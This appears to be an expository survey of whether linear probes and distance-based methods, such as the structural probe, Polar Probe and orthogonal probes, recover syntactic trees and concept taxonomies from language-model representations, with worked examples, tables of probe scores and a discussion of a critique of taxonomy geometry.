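# Can linear and distance-based interpretability methods capture hierarchical structure in language models?

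## Trees, nested dependencies and what a linear reading is

In a hierarchical structure, usually drawn as a tree, some parts contain or govern others. Sentences are hierarchical because clauses can contain other clauses. So are strings of nested brackets, taxonomies (a greyhound is a dog, and a dog is a mammal) and plans whose steps break down into smaller steps. Large language models produce all of these. Researchers want to know whether the models also represent this nesting internally in a readable form, and whether interpretability tools would find it.

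Many of those tools are linear. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a linear tool takes a weighted sum of those numbers or multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. Distance-based tools measure how far apart two vectors are, often after such a multiplication. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list successes of the linear approach with the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places and the pieces on an Othello board. Each of these is a property of one thing, whereas a tree consists of relations between things, which a list of its parts would leave out.

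In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. Addition has no order, so a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck produce the same sum. A tool that only lists active features misses this relation even when the network keeps it in some other form. If a model's reasoning is nested, with one goal serving another, someone who reads only flat features could identify every part of the reasoning and still not know which goal serves the other.

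Linear algebra can encode order by using two different matrices, A and B, and representing the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, so that (x, y) and (y, x) have different vectors. For a tree, Wattenberg and Viégas build each parent from its two children as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂ and repeat the step up to the root. Because M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ generally differ, a concept has a different vector for each position it can occupy in the tree. These vectors look unrelated, so a catalogue of features would list them as separate entries. Nesting and linearity are therefore compatible in principle, but whether real networks do anything like this is an open question that only experiments can settle.

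### One sentence and its tree

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to the word it modifies or completes. In the sentence "The cat that the fox chases moves", the root is "moves", and its subject, "cat", attaches to it. The first "The" and the verb of the relative clause, "chases", attach to "cat". "That" and "fox" attach to "chases", and the second "the" attaches to "fox". A word's depth is the number of edges between it and the root, so the depths in sentence order are 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, 0.

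In this sentence, the distance between two words differs from their distance in the tree. "Cat" and "moves" are five words apart but only one edge apart. "Chases" and "moves" are adjacent but two edges apart, because the path between them goes through "cat". A model that relied on neighbouring words would wrongly identify the fox as the one that moves. Swapping the two animals gives "The fox that the cat chases moves", which has the same seven words but a different meaning, so this is a grammatical version of the duck and capybara example.

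The link from "cat" to "moves" also encloses the link from "fox" to "chases", which makes it a nested dependency. If "cat" and "moves" are the outer pair of brackets and "fox" and "chases" the inner pair, the sentence has the shape `( [ ] )`. The Dyck languages are the sets of correctly nested bracket strings. For a single kind of bracket, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) requires that no prefix of the string contain more closing than opening brackets and that the whole string contain equally many of each. So `(())` belongs to the language, while `)(()` breaks the first condition at its first character. A running count is enough to check one kind of bracket, but with two or more kinds it is not, because each closing bracket must also match the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

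Experiments mostly use a bounded version, Dyck-(k, m), with k kinds of bracket and at most m open at once. Depth is the number of brackets still open. In the string ([{}]), an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The bound has some basis in natural language. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) cites linguistic work by Karlsson on which a depth of three is enough for the nesting of clauses in European languages. The task can be to predict, after every bracket, which tokens may legally come next. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) prefers this to a yes-or-no judgement on whole strings, because it is hard to design invalid strings that a model can't detect by a shortcut. Brackets are useful for interpretability because the experimenter knows the true depth and the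 true partner of every bracket, and can check any reading of the model against them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. If x is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is x + a + f, where a comes from the layer's attention block and f from its feed-forward block. At any point, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs so far. A later layer can erase an earlier output only by adding its negative.

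The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and information moves between positions only through attention heads, of which each layer has several. Each head computes a score for each pair of positions, which determines how much one position draws on the other, and separately determines what to copy across. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods (Zhang, Zhang, et al., 2026), writes this score as xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W is a matrix specific to the head, so the score depends on both positions' vectors together. A high score for "moves" drawing on "cat" would in effect represent an edge of the tree, and that edge would be present in the pattern of scores before it was present in any single vector.

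A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as a word's depth in a parse tree, from another model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the property is called decodable. A linear probe computes only w·x + b, where x is the internal vector and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. The structural probe, the best-known attempt to read syntax this way, fits a linear map under which squared distances between word vectors approximate the distances between those words in the parse tree.

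Ablation and activation patching change the model's internal state instead of observing it. In both, Zhang and colleagues explain, the researcher sets one internal component to a new value, holds the rest fixed, and records the change in some output, such as the probability of a particular next word. The new value is zero or an average in ablation, and comes from a run on a different input in activation patching. For example, a researcher could run a model on "The cat that the fox chases", run it again with "cats", and copy the vector at "cats" into the first run in place of the vector at "cat". If "move" then becomes likelier than "moves", that vector carried the number of the subject. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for such experiments, describes a finer variant called path patching, which changes only what passes from one chosen component to another. Researchers use path patching, among other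 methods, to isolate a circuit, a set of heads and other components that carry out a computation together.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how networks store information. It grew out of a 2013 finding about word vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction in the vector space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the modern version, in which a network represents features of its input as directions, and a vector is a sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. The paper argues that we should expect this because the next layer begins with a linear operation, which can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a non-linear code would take more work to unpack. Lee and colleagues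 counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

It has meant different things in those papers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The strong form now has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. Such counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because it doesn't claim that any particular feature is a direction. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that trees are represented linearly.

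Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drew a different set of distinctions, according to what one does with the direction:

- On the subspace reading, the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and all similar pairs lie along one shared line.
- On the measurement reading, a linear probe can recover the value of the concept, for instance whether the next word will be French or English.
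- On the intervention reading, adding a vector changes that value and leaves other concepts alone, so that the output switches from English to French.

They proved that the three readings coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, and found supporting evidence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Their proof covers only the final layer, while Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Trees also fit some of the readings better than others. Measuring a word's depth with a probe makes obvious sense, but it is much less clear how adding a "one level deeper" vector should change the next word.

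Methods that rely on distance depend on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues note that multiplying all the output-word vectors by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction of the model unchanged but changes lengths and angles. A raw distance between two such vectors therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A method that first fits its own linear map is safer, since the fitted map can undo the change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point to probes and steering vectors, the vectors that researchers add to change a model's behaviour. Both have the same number of entries, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

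A linear probe may not be able to read features even if the model stores them linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered a network with m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. On the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but the requirement grows roughly with k² if a linear probe must recover each feature. Their theorem concerns features in general, but if each edge of a tree counted as a feature, long and deeply nested sentences would require the most dimensions.

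Lee and colleagues argue that to be testable, a claim that language models represent something linearly has to name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of data. They illustrate this with a small model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 per cent. Whether the representation appeared linear depended on how the experimenters described the feature. By this standard, "language models represent syntax linearly" is too vague to test, and would have to be narrowed to something like "some linear map recovers each word's depth from layer 15 of this model, within a stated error, on these sentences".

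### What it means to capture a tree

Even a claim that precise could be true in a weaker sense than we want, because "capture" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a probe can decode the structure. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation and distinguish it from claims about use. A network may contain information that it never uses. Conversely, a linear probe's failure shows only that the structure is not linearly readable there, and a more flexible probe might find it.

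A stronger meaning is that the model causally uses the structure, so that changing its internal record of the tree changes what it writes in the way the new tree would predict. Only interventions such as patching and ablation can show this. The strongest meaning is that the method explains how the model arrives at the structure. Smith asks whether "with an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognises Arabic, and concludes that it mostly leaves that unexplained, since the feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well. Similarly, a direction that tracked depth perfectly, and that the model demonstrably used, would not explain how the model worked out that "chases" belongs to the fox and "moves" to the cat.

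Research on nesting in language models has produced three views of how models represent the tree. The first is that the tree is encoded in linear geometry, and the right linear map recovers its depths and distances. The second is that models store it in non-linear or curved codes, which a linear map distorts or misses. The third is that attention circuits carry the nesting more than any stored geometry does. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that in BERT, an early transformer, individual heads identified the direct objects of verbs or the determiners of nouns with over 75 per cent accuracy. These views overlap more than their advocates sometimes allow, since a head could find the link between "cat" and "moves" and write it into the residual stream, where a linear probe would detect it.

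## Reading a sentence's tree from distances between word vectors

The main evidence for the first view, that linear geometry encodes the tree, comes from the structural probe, introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019). Earlier probes had mostly been used to find one property at a time, such as a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Manning tested whether a sentence's word vectors contain its whole dependency tree.

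The method uses tree distance, the number of edges between two words in the tree, rather than word distance, the number of positions between them in the sentence. Tree distances determine the tree, because the pairs at distance one are its edges. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove that undirected trees and their sets of distances correspond one to one. So if the distances between word vectors match the tree distances, the tree can be recovered from the vectors.

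A language model has a plausible reason to learn these distances. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four edges away. Tracking the tree distances helps a model predict what comes next, since a chef who is out of food will probably stock up at the store, whereas an empty store would send the chef elsewhere.

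### The probe step by step

A word's vector encodes much besides syntax, so we shouldn't expect raw distances between vectors to match tree distances. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix B before measuring. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words at some layer, the predicted tree distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

the squared length of the difference between the two mapped vectors. If each h has m entries and B has k rows, the mapped vectors have k entries, and a small k restricts the probe to a small part of the space. B is all that the probe learns, and a single B has to work for every sentence.

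Hewitt and Manning fitted B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with annotated parse trees. For a sentence of n words with true tree distances d(i, j), the error is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

and training adjusts B by gradient descent to reduce the total over all the sentences. If "cat" and "moves", which are one edge apart, landed at a squared distance of 1.4, that pair would add 0.4 to the sum. Dividing by n², the number of pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating. The language model stays fixed throughout, and its own training involved no parse trees.

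To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the true tree's edges that appear in the predicted tree, ignoring direction and labels. Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which also covers pairs of words with no direct link.

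Distance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two linked words governs the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict each word's depth in the tree. This probe maps the word's vector h with its own matrix B, and the squared length ‖Bh‖² approximates the depth. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and in any linked pair the deeper word is the dependent.

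Only the map B is linear, because the last step squares its output. With A = BᵀB, the predicted distance expands to hᵢᵀAhᵢ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀAhⱼ. The final term has the same form as the score xᵢᵀWxⱼ that an attention head computes for a pair of positions. Attention heads could therefore in principle use a tree stored in this geometry, although the probe's success doesn't show that any do.

### Scores for ELMo, BERT and the baselines

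Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to BERT, which uses attention, and to ELMo, a 2018 model whose recurrent networks process a sentence word by word. They needed baselines because a probe might learn to parse by itself, given any informative input. The simplest baseline links each word to the next. The other three start from ELMo's layer 0, which computes a vector from each word's spelling and ignores its context. One uses these vectors unchanged, Decay0 averages them across the sentence with weights that halve with each word of distance, and Proj0 passes them through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights.

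| Vectors | Attachment score (%) | Root found (%) | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
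| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

At layer 16 of BERT-large, the 24-layer version, the probe recovered 81.7 per cent of the edges, which leaves three or four wrong edges in a typical twenty-word sentence. The most informative comparison is with Proj0, a baseline with the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but none of its training. Proj0 reached 59.8 per cent, mostly by linking adjacent words with a few simple deviations, which works because about half of the edges in English trees join adjacent words. The trained models scored between 17 points (ELMo) and 23 points (BERT-large) higher than Proj0, and this difference is the evidence that training produces syntactic geometry.

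The map could also be quite small. The vectors had 768 or 1,024 entries, but accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128. Researchers still use much the same method. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) keeps the squared distance and the 2019 loss, and sets k to 64.

Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. They wanted to test a stricter claim, that the space encodes the tree distance between every pair of words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured how much this strictness lowers parsing accuracy. They trained the same kind of map B with a standard parsing loss, which compares the total length of the true tree with that of the predicted spanning tree. This loss can reach zero if linked words are merely near each other and all other pairs are far apart. On multilingual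 BERT, it raised attachment scores in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English.

The structural probe's distances, however, correlated better with the true distances in all nine languages. Most of that advantage disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from the predicted trees. Their experiment used BERT's final layer and different treebanks, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. But it shows that a structural probe's attachment score can considerably understate how much of a tree a linear map can recover, because training the same kind of map on the same vectors with a different loss changed the result.

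### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found by experiment that squared distances fit better than plain ones, but they didn't explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical reason. Squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly, while plain distances can't if the tree branches.

The sentence "The cat that the fox chases moves" shows the problem. In its tree, "chases" has three neighbours: "cat", "that" and "fox". Each is one edge from "chases" and two edges from the other two. If plain distances between word vectors matched these numbers, "cat" and "that" would be two units apart and "chases" would be one unit from each, so "chases" would have to be their midpoint. By the same reasoning, "chases" would be the midpoint between "cat" and "fox". Then "that" and "fox" would be the same point, although they should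 be two units apart. The same contradiction arises at any word with three or more neighbours, so plain distances can match a tree exactly only if it is an unbranched chain.

With squared distances, two neighbours of the same word should have a squared distance of two, which puts them √2, or about 1.41, apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is the distance between the ends of two perpendicular arms of length one. The neighbours of "chases" can therefore sit at the ends of three perpendicular arms, like the edges that meet at the corner of a cube.

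Coenen and colleagues extend this to whole trees. They give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. They place the root at the origin and every other word at the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root. The example has six edges, so each word has six coordinates. The table lists them in the order moves–cat, cat–The, cat–chases, chases–that, chases–fox and fox–the.

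| Word | Position | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| that | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| the | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| fox | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| chases | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| moves | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

When we subtract one word's position from another's, the edges they share on the way down from the root cancel, leaving only the path between the two words. Each edge on that path adds exactly one to the squared distance. The first "The" and "fox" differ in the second, third and fifth coordinates, so their squared distance is three, and the path between them runs through "cat" and "chases". "Chases" and "moves" are adjacent in the sentence but have a squared distance of two because two edges separate them in the tree. The squared length of each position equals the word's depth, which is the quantity the depth probe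 estimates. A tree of n words always fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions.

Two is also the smallest power that works for every tree. With any lower power, a word's neighbours in the tree would all have to be at distance one from the word and at some fixed distance greater than √2 from each other. But among k points at distance one from a centre, at least one pair is no more than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart, and this limit shrinks towards √2 as k grows, so any power below two fails for a word with enough neighbours. Higher powers also work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the geometry they produce.

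A linear map can therefore hold a whole tree, however deep the nesting, so the hierarchical structure of language is no objection to linear geometry. A critic of the first view has to show that real models don't store trees in this way or don't use them. The construction doesn't prove that models do, only that such an arrangement exists for each tree. The claim made for the probe is stronger, namely that one map finds approximately this arrangement in every sentence.

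Nearly perpendicular vectors would be enough, and random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many more dimensions than the tree has edges. Offsetting each word from its head by a random vector of about unit length therefore gives approximately the right distances. Each step requires only the head's position, not the structure of the whole sentence, which makes it more plausible that a network could learn something similar.

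BERT's geometry deviates systematically from the ideal, in which every tree edge has a squared length of 1. After applying Hewitt and Manning's map to layer 16 of BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Prepositions tended to lie too close to words they relate to. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that probe accuracy also varies widely between relations and is lower for those whose head words have more diverse vectors. Other researchers have changed the probe's geometry, using a non-linear map in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) and a curved space in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021).

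### Adding direction and labels

Even a perfect set of tree distances leaves out part of the syntax. In "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", both nouns are one edge from the verb and two edges from each other. Depth doesn't distinguish the sentences either, because both nouns are at depth one. The tree also needs labels marking the subject and object to show who is chasing whom.

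The direction of each edge is easier to recover. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combined the distance and depth probes. They allowed edges only from a shallower word to a deeper one, then searched for the best tree with the shallowest word as its root. They tested this on treebanks in 13 languages, each annotated under two schemes. In a phrase like "has chased", the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme makes "chased" the head, while a variant of it chooses "has". On multilingual BERT, the probe scored up to four points higher on average with the first scheme, although Basque and Turkish showed the opposite pattern. Ordinary parsers did about equally well on both (89.9 and 89.6 per cent), so the second kind of tree isn't simply harder to learn. A probe therefore has no single "true tree" to be scored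 against, and some of its errors may reflect the annotators' choice of scheme.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) rewrites the probe so that one training run can fit several structures. Any matrix B can be factored as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space without changing lengths, and D stretches it along its axes. U is applied last and doesn't affect distances, so it can be dropped. This leaves a rotation followed by one scaling factor per dimension. The orthogonal probe can express everything the original can, but several tasks can now share the rotation while each has its own scaling factors, which show the dimensions the task relies on.

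On BERT-large, most of the scaling factors shrank to nearly zero during training. Tree distance used 189 of the 1,024 dimensions and depth used 137, with almost the same correlations as the original probe (0.84 and 0.86). When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty for using more dimensions, a single dimension still gave a correlation of 0.82 with depth. Training for distance and depth together produced directed trees in one run, with 77.5 per cent of words attached to the correct head.

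They also trained both kinds of probe on random trees, where any success must come from memorizing the training data. The orthogonal probe memorized less, with a correlation of 0.22 for distances and 0.14 for depths, compared with 0.24 and 0.21 for the original. They fitted the same kind of probe to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a taxonomy, and at layer 16 it used none of the dimensions used for syntax. A single vector can apparently encode two hierarchies at once, in separate subspaces. The syntax dimensions did overlap with those for a word's position in the sentence.

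The Polar Probe adds grammatical labels to the links in the tree. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the distance between two mapped vectors shows whether the words are linked, and that the direction from one to the other shows their grammatical relation. They trained one map for both purposes by adding ten times an angular loss to the structural probe's loss. The angular loss averages (cos θ − t)² over pairs of edges, where θ is the angle between the two mapped edges and t is 1 if they have the same grammatical relation and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes all subject edges to point the same way, and perpendicular to all object edges. To label a new edge, the researcher compares it with the average direction for each relation and picks the closest match. The sign of the cosine shows which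 word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well the angle separates pairs of edges with the same relation from pairs with different relations, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance. The Polar Probe reached 95 per cent, the structural probe 74 per cent, and the raw vectors 80 per cent. A Polar Probe trained on a model with random weights stayed at 50 per cent, so the probe can't produce this structure from an untrained model's vectors. The strictest measure is the share of edges with the right words, direction and label. At layer 16, this was 70.2 per cent for BERT-large, 60.6 per cent for Mistral-7B and 62.9 per cent for Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2 score was almost twice the structural probe's, and 128 dimensions were enough. The method therefore also works on models that generate text, though with lower scores than on BERT.

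The two parts of the loss can conflict, for example in nested clauses. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", both "cat" and "fox" are subjects, so their edges should both equal the same unit vector s. If r is the vector for the edge between "cat" and "chases", the path from "moves" down to "fox" adds up to s + r + s = 2s + r. Its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5, but the tree distance is 3. On the path between the two determiners, the determiners' own edges cancel, so the squared distance is 2, but the tree distance is 4. No map can satisfy both requirements exactly in this sentence.

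The minimum spanning tree is correct despite the conflict, because all six true edges still have a squared length of one and every other pair of words has a squared distance of at least two. This may explain why the Polar Probe matched the structural probe's attachment score without improving on it. The conflict does weaken the stricter claim that the geometry encodes every pairwise distance.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also built 100 sentences with nested structure, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". After the mapping, the words of the main clause had nearly the same arrangement as in the short version, "The book fascinates my teacher", as we'd expect if the code for a relation didn't depend on what is nested inside it. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes largely from two-dimensional projections of sentences built on one template. *Probing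 Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by largely the same team, found that both probes become less accurate for links between distant words and links deep in the tree.

None of these probes represents phrases as units. Many grammars treat "the fox" as a constituent with its own node in the tree, but the probes measure distances between words, and that node has no word vector. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) looks for phrases directly. The distance-based probes also need annotated trees for training, so, as Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge, they can recover only a structure that the researcher already knows. Linguists have annotated thousands of English sentences, so this restriction is mild for English grammar, but it is severe for any hierarchy that nobody has described.

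### The order in which trees form across layers

The scores so far come from one layer at a time. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how the tree develops from layer to layer. It distinguishes the edges inside small phrases from the skeleton of the clause, meaning the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the edge between "The" and "film" is inside a phrase, while the edges from "received" to "film" and "reviews" are part of the skeleton.

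For each layer, the study fits a structural probe to a weighted mix of that layer and all earlier ones and computes separate attachment scores for the two kinds of edges. It then calculates an expected layer, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer improves the score. If half the improvement came at layer 2 and half at layer 6, the expected layer would be 4. The data were 50,000 Wikipedia sentences with trees from an automatic parser.

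In all four sentence types studied, both BERT-base and BERT-large formed phrases first and the skeleton last, so BERT appears to build trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, which sees only the words to the left of each position, phrase edges and skeleton edges emerged at about the same layers. The bottom-up order may therefore be specific to models like BERT that see the whole sentence at once, which would limit its relevance to today's text generators.

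The study also tested whether timing matters for subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability than the version with "avoids" in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large did so in 983. The skeleton tended to form unusually early when BERT-base failed and unusually late when BERT-large failed. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as a sign of an optimal range of layers for assembling the clause. But the comparison rests on only 16 failures for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large, the two models show opposite patterns, and the study didn't change the timing to see whether errors followed. It also left out sentences with relative clauses, so it doesn't show when the link between "cat" and "moves" forms relative to the link between "fox" and "chases" nested inside it.

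## Linear readings of concept hierarchies and reasoning trees

If linear geometry encodes hierarchy in general and not only syntax, it should also encode taxonomies and the trees that a model works through when it reasons. Unlike a parse tree, which describes a single sentence, a taxonomy applies across sentences. For example, dogs are mammals and mammals are animals wherever the words occur.

### Taxonomies as sums of perpendicular vectors

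Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended their 2023 framework to taxonomies. They worked at the model's output, where each word in the vocabulary has a fixed vector. A word becomes more likely as the dot product between its vector and the context vector grows. They first whitened the word vectors, shifting and rescaling them to spread equally in all directions.

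Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" so that adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely without changing other concepts, including the balance between mammals and birds. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". Words for other things have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues call the shared value b and scale the animal vector so that its squared length is also b.

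The main theorem follows quickly. Let a be the animal vector and m the mammal vector. Since m stands for what mammal words have in common, it should have the same dot product with a as those words do. So a·m = b = a·a, which gives a·(m − a) = 0. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part, and the dog vector adds a further perpendicular part. Coenen and colleagues' ideal arrangement for sentences has nearly the same form, with each word at the sum of the perpendicular edge vectors on its path from the root. But the theorem doesn't imply that the parts that distinguish siblings, such as mammals and birds, are perpendicular to each other, so squared distances needn't match tree distances.

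Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, and found much the same in LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words and held out the rest. Words that belong to a concept should score one, and other words zero. For noun concepts, the held-out words averaged close to one and random words close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the average for held-out words also fell to about zero.

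Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the context vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by an average of only −0.06, although individual pairs varied by more than one. Because the output layer is linear, these figures follow from dot products alone and don't show that earlier layers use the taxonomy.

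### The objection from random concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran the original code on nonsense categories and found much the same right angles as in the plots for animals. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists one of these categories, which begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites. The plots for animal categories looked the same even with random, untrained word vectors.

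Part of the explanation is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening also makes word vectors closer to perpendicular, and exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as words.

Suppose three words have perpendicular unit vectors u, v and w, and we call all three "bleggs" and only the first a "lant". Scaled to the length that Park and colleagues require, the blegg vector is (u + v + w)/3 and the lant vector is u. Their dot product is 1/3, which is also the squared length of the blegg vector, so lant minus blegg is perpendicular to blegg. Golechha and colleagues omit the division by three, which breaks this relation, but their conclusion still holds. The same calculation works for any set of perpendicular words and any subset of it,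 even if the groupings are meaningless. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far more than its dimensions, so the relation is only approximate there.

In a reply, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised version. Park also noted that the emotion plot had not used an estimate of the joy vector. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. The theory allows a positive cosine because both vectors would contain the vector for "emotion".

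One of the new baselines replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a random parent r is nearly perpendicular to the child c, then (c − r)·r is about −‖r‖², which can't be close to zero. If the vectors also have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71 regardless of what the concepts mean.

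Another baseline is more convincing. Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70 per cent of words, so some words used to estimate the mammal vector were not used to estimate the animal vector. The right angles remained with the real word vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones, where the cosines moved to around −0.2. Set inclusion alone would give roughly the same result, since the expected cosine is −0.24 for perpendicular word vectors and a child concept half the size of its parent.

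The objection therefore holds for the original plots but not for the revised experiment, where mammal words carry the full animal component even when they are not used to estimate it. This is good evidence that WordNet categories have shared directions at the output. The right angle adds little, because it follows from the full animal component and the choice of length. Park and colleagues also claim that sibling concepts form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on). The evidence for this is weaker still, because random categories also form simplices and the reply included no baseline for comparison.

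Shared directions could also come from simple word statistics. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often. The association falls roughly exponentially with tree distance d, with a fit of 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for a small taxonomy of organisms. They prove that if the association is positive, depends only on tree distance and decreases with it, the main axes of the resulting word vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. One early axis varies only with depth. The next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

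The axes line up with the branches because the tree is symmetric. One contrast gives the plant side of the tree positive values and the animal side equal negative ones. The two sides are equally far from the root, so their values cancel there, and the contrast doesn't mix with patterns that treat both sides alike. This broad contrast also carries more of the variance than narrower ones because it involves more words. With the fitted curve and a tree of seven concepts, its eigenvalue is about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the contrast between birds and fish.

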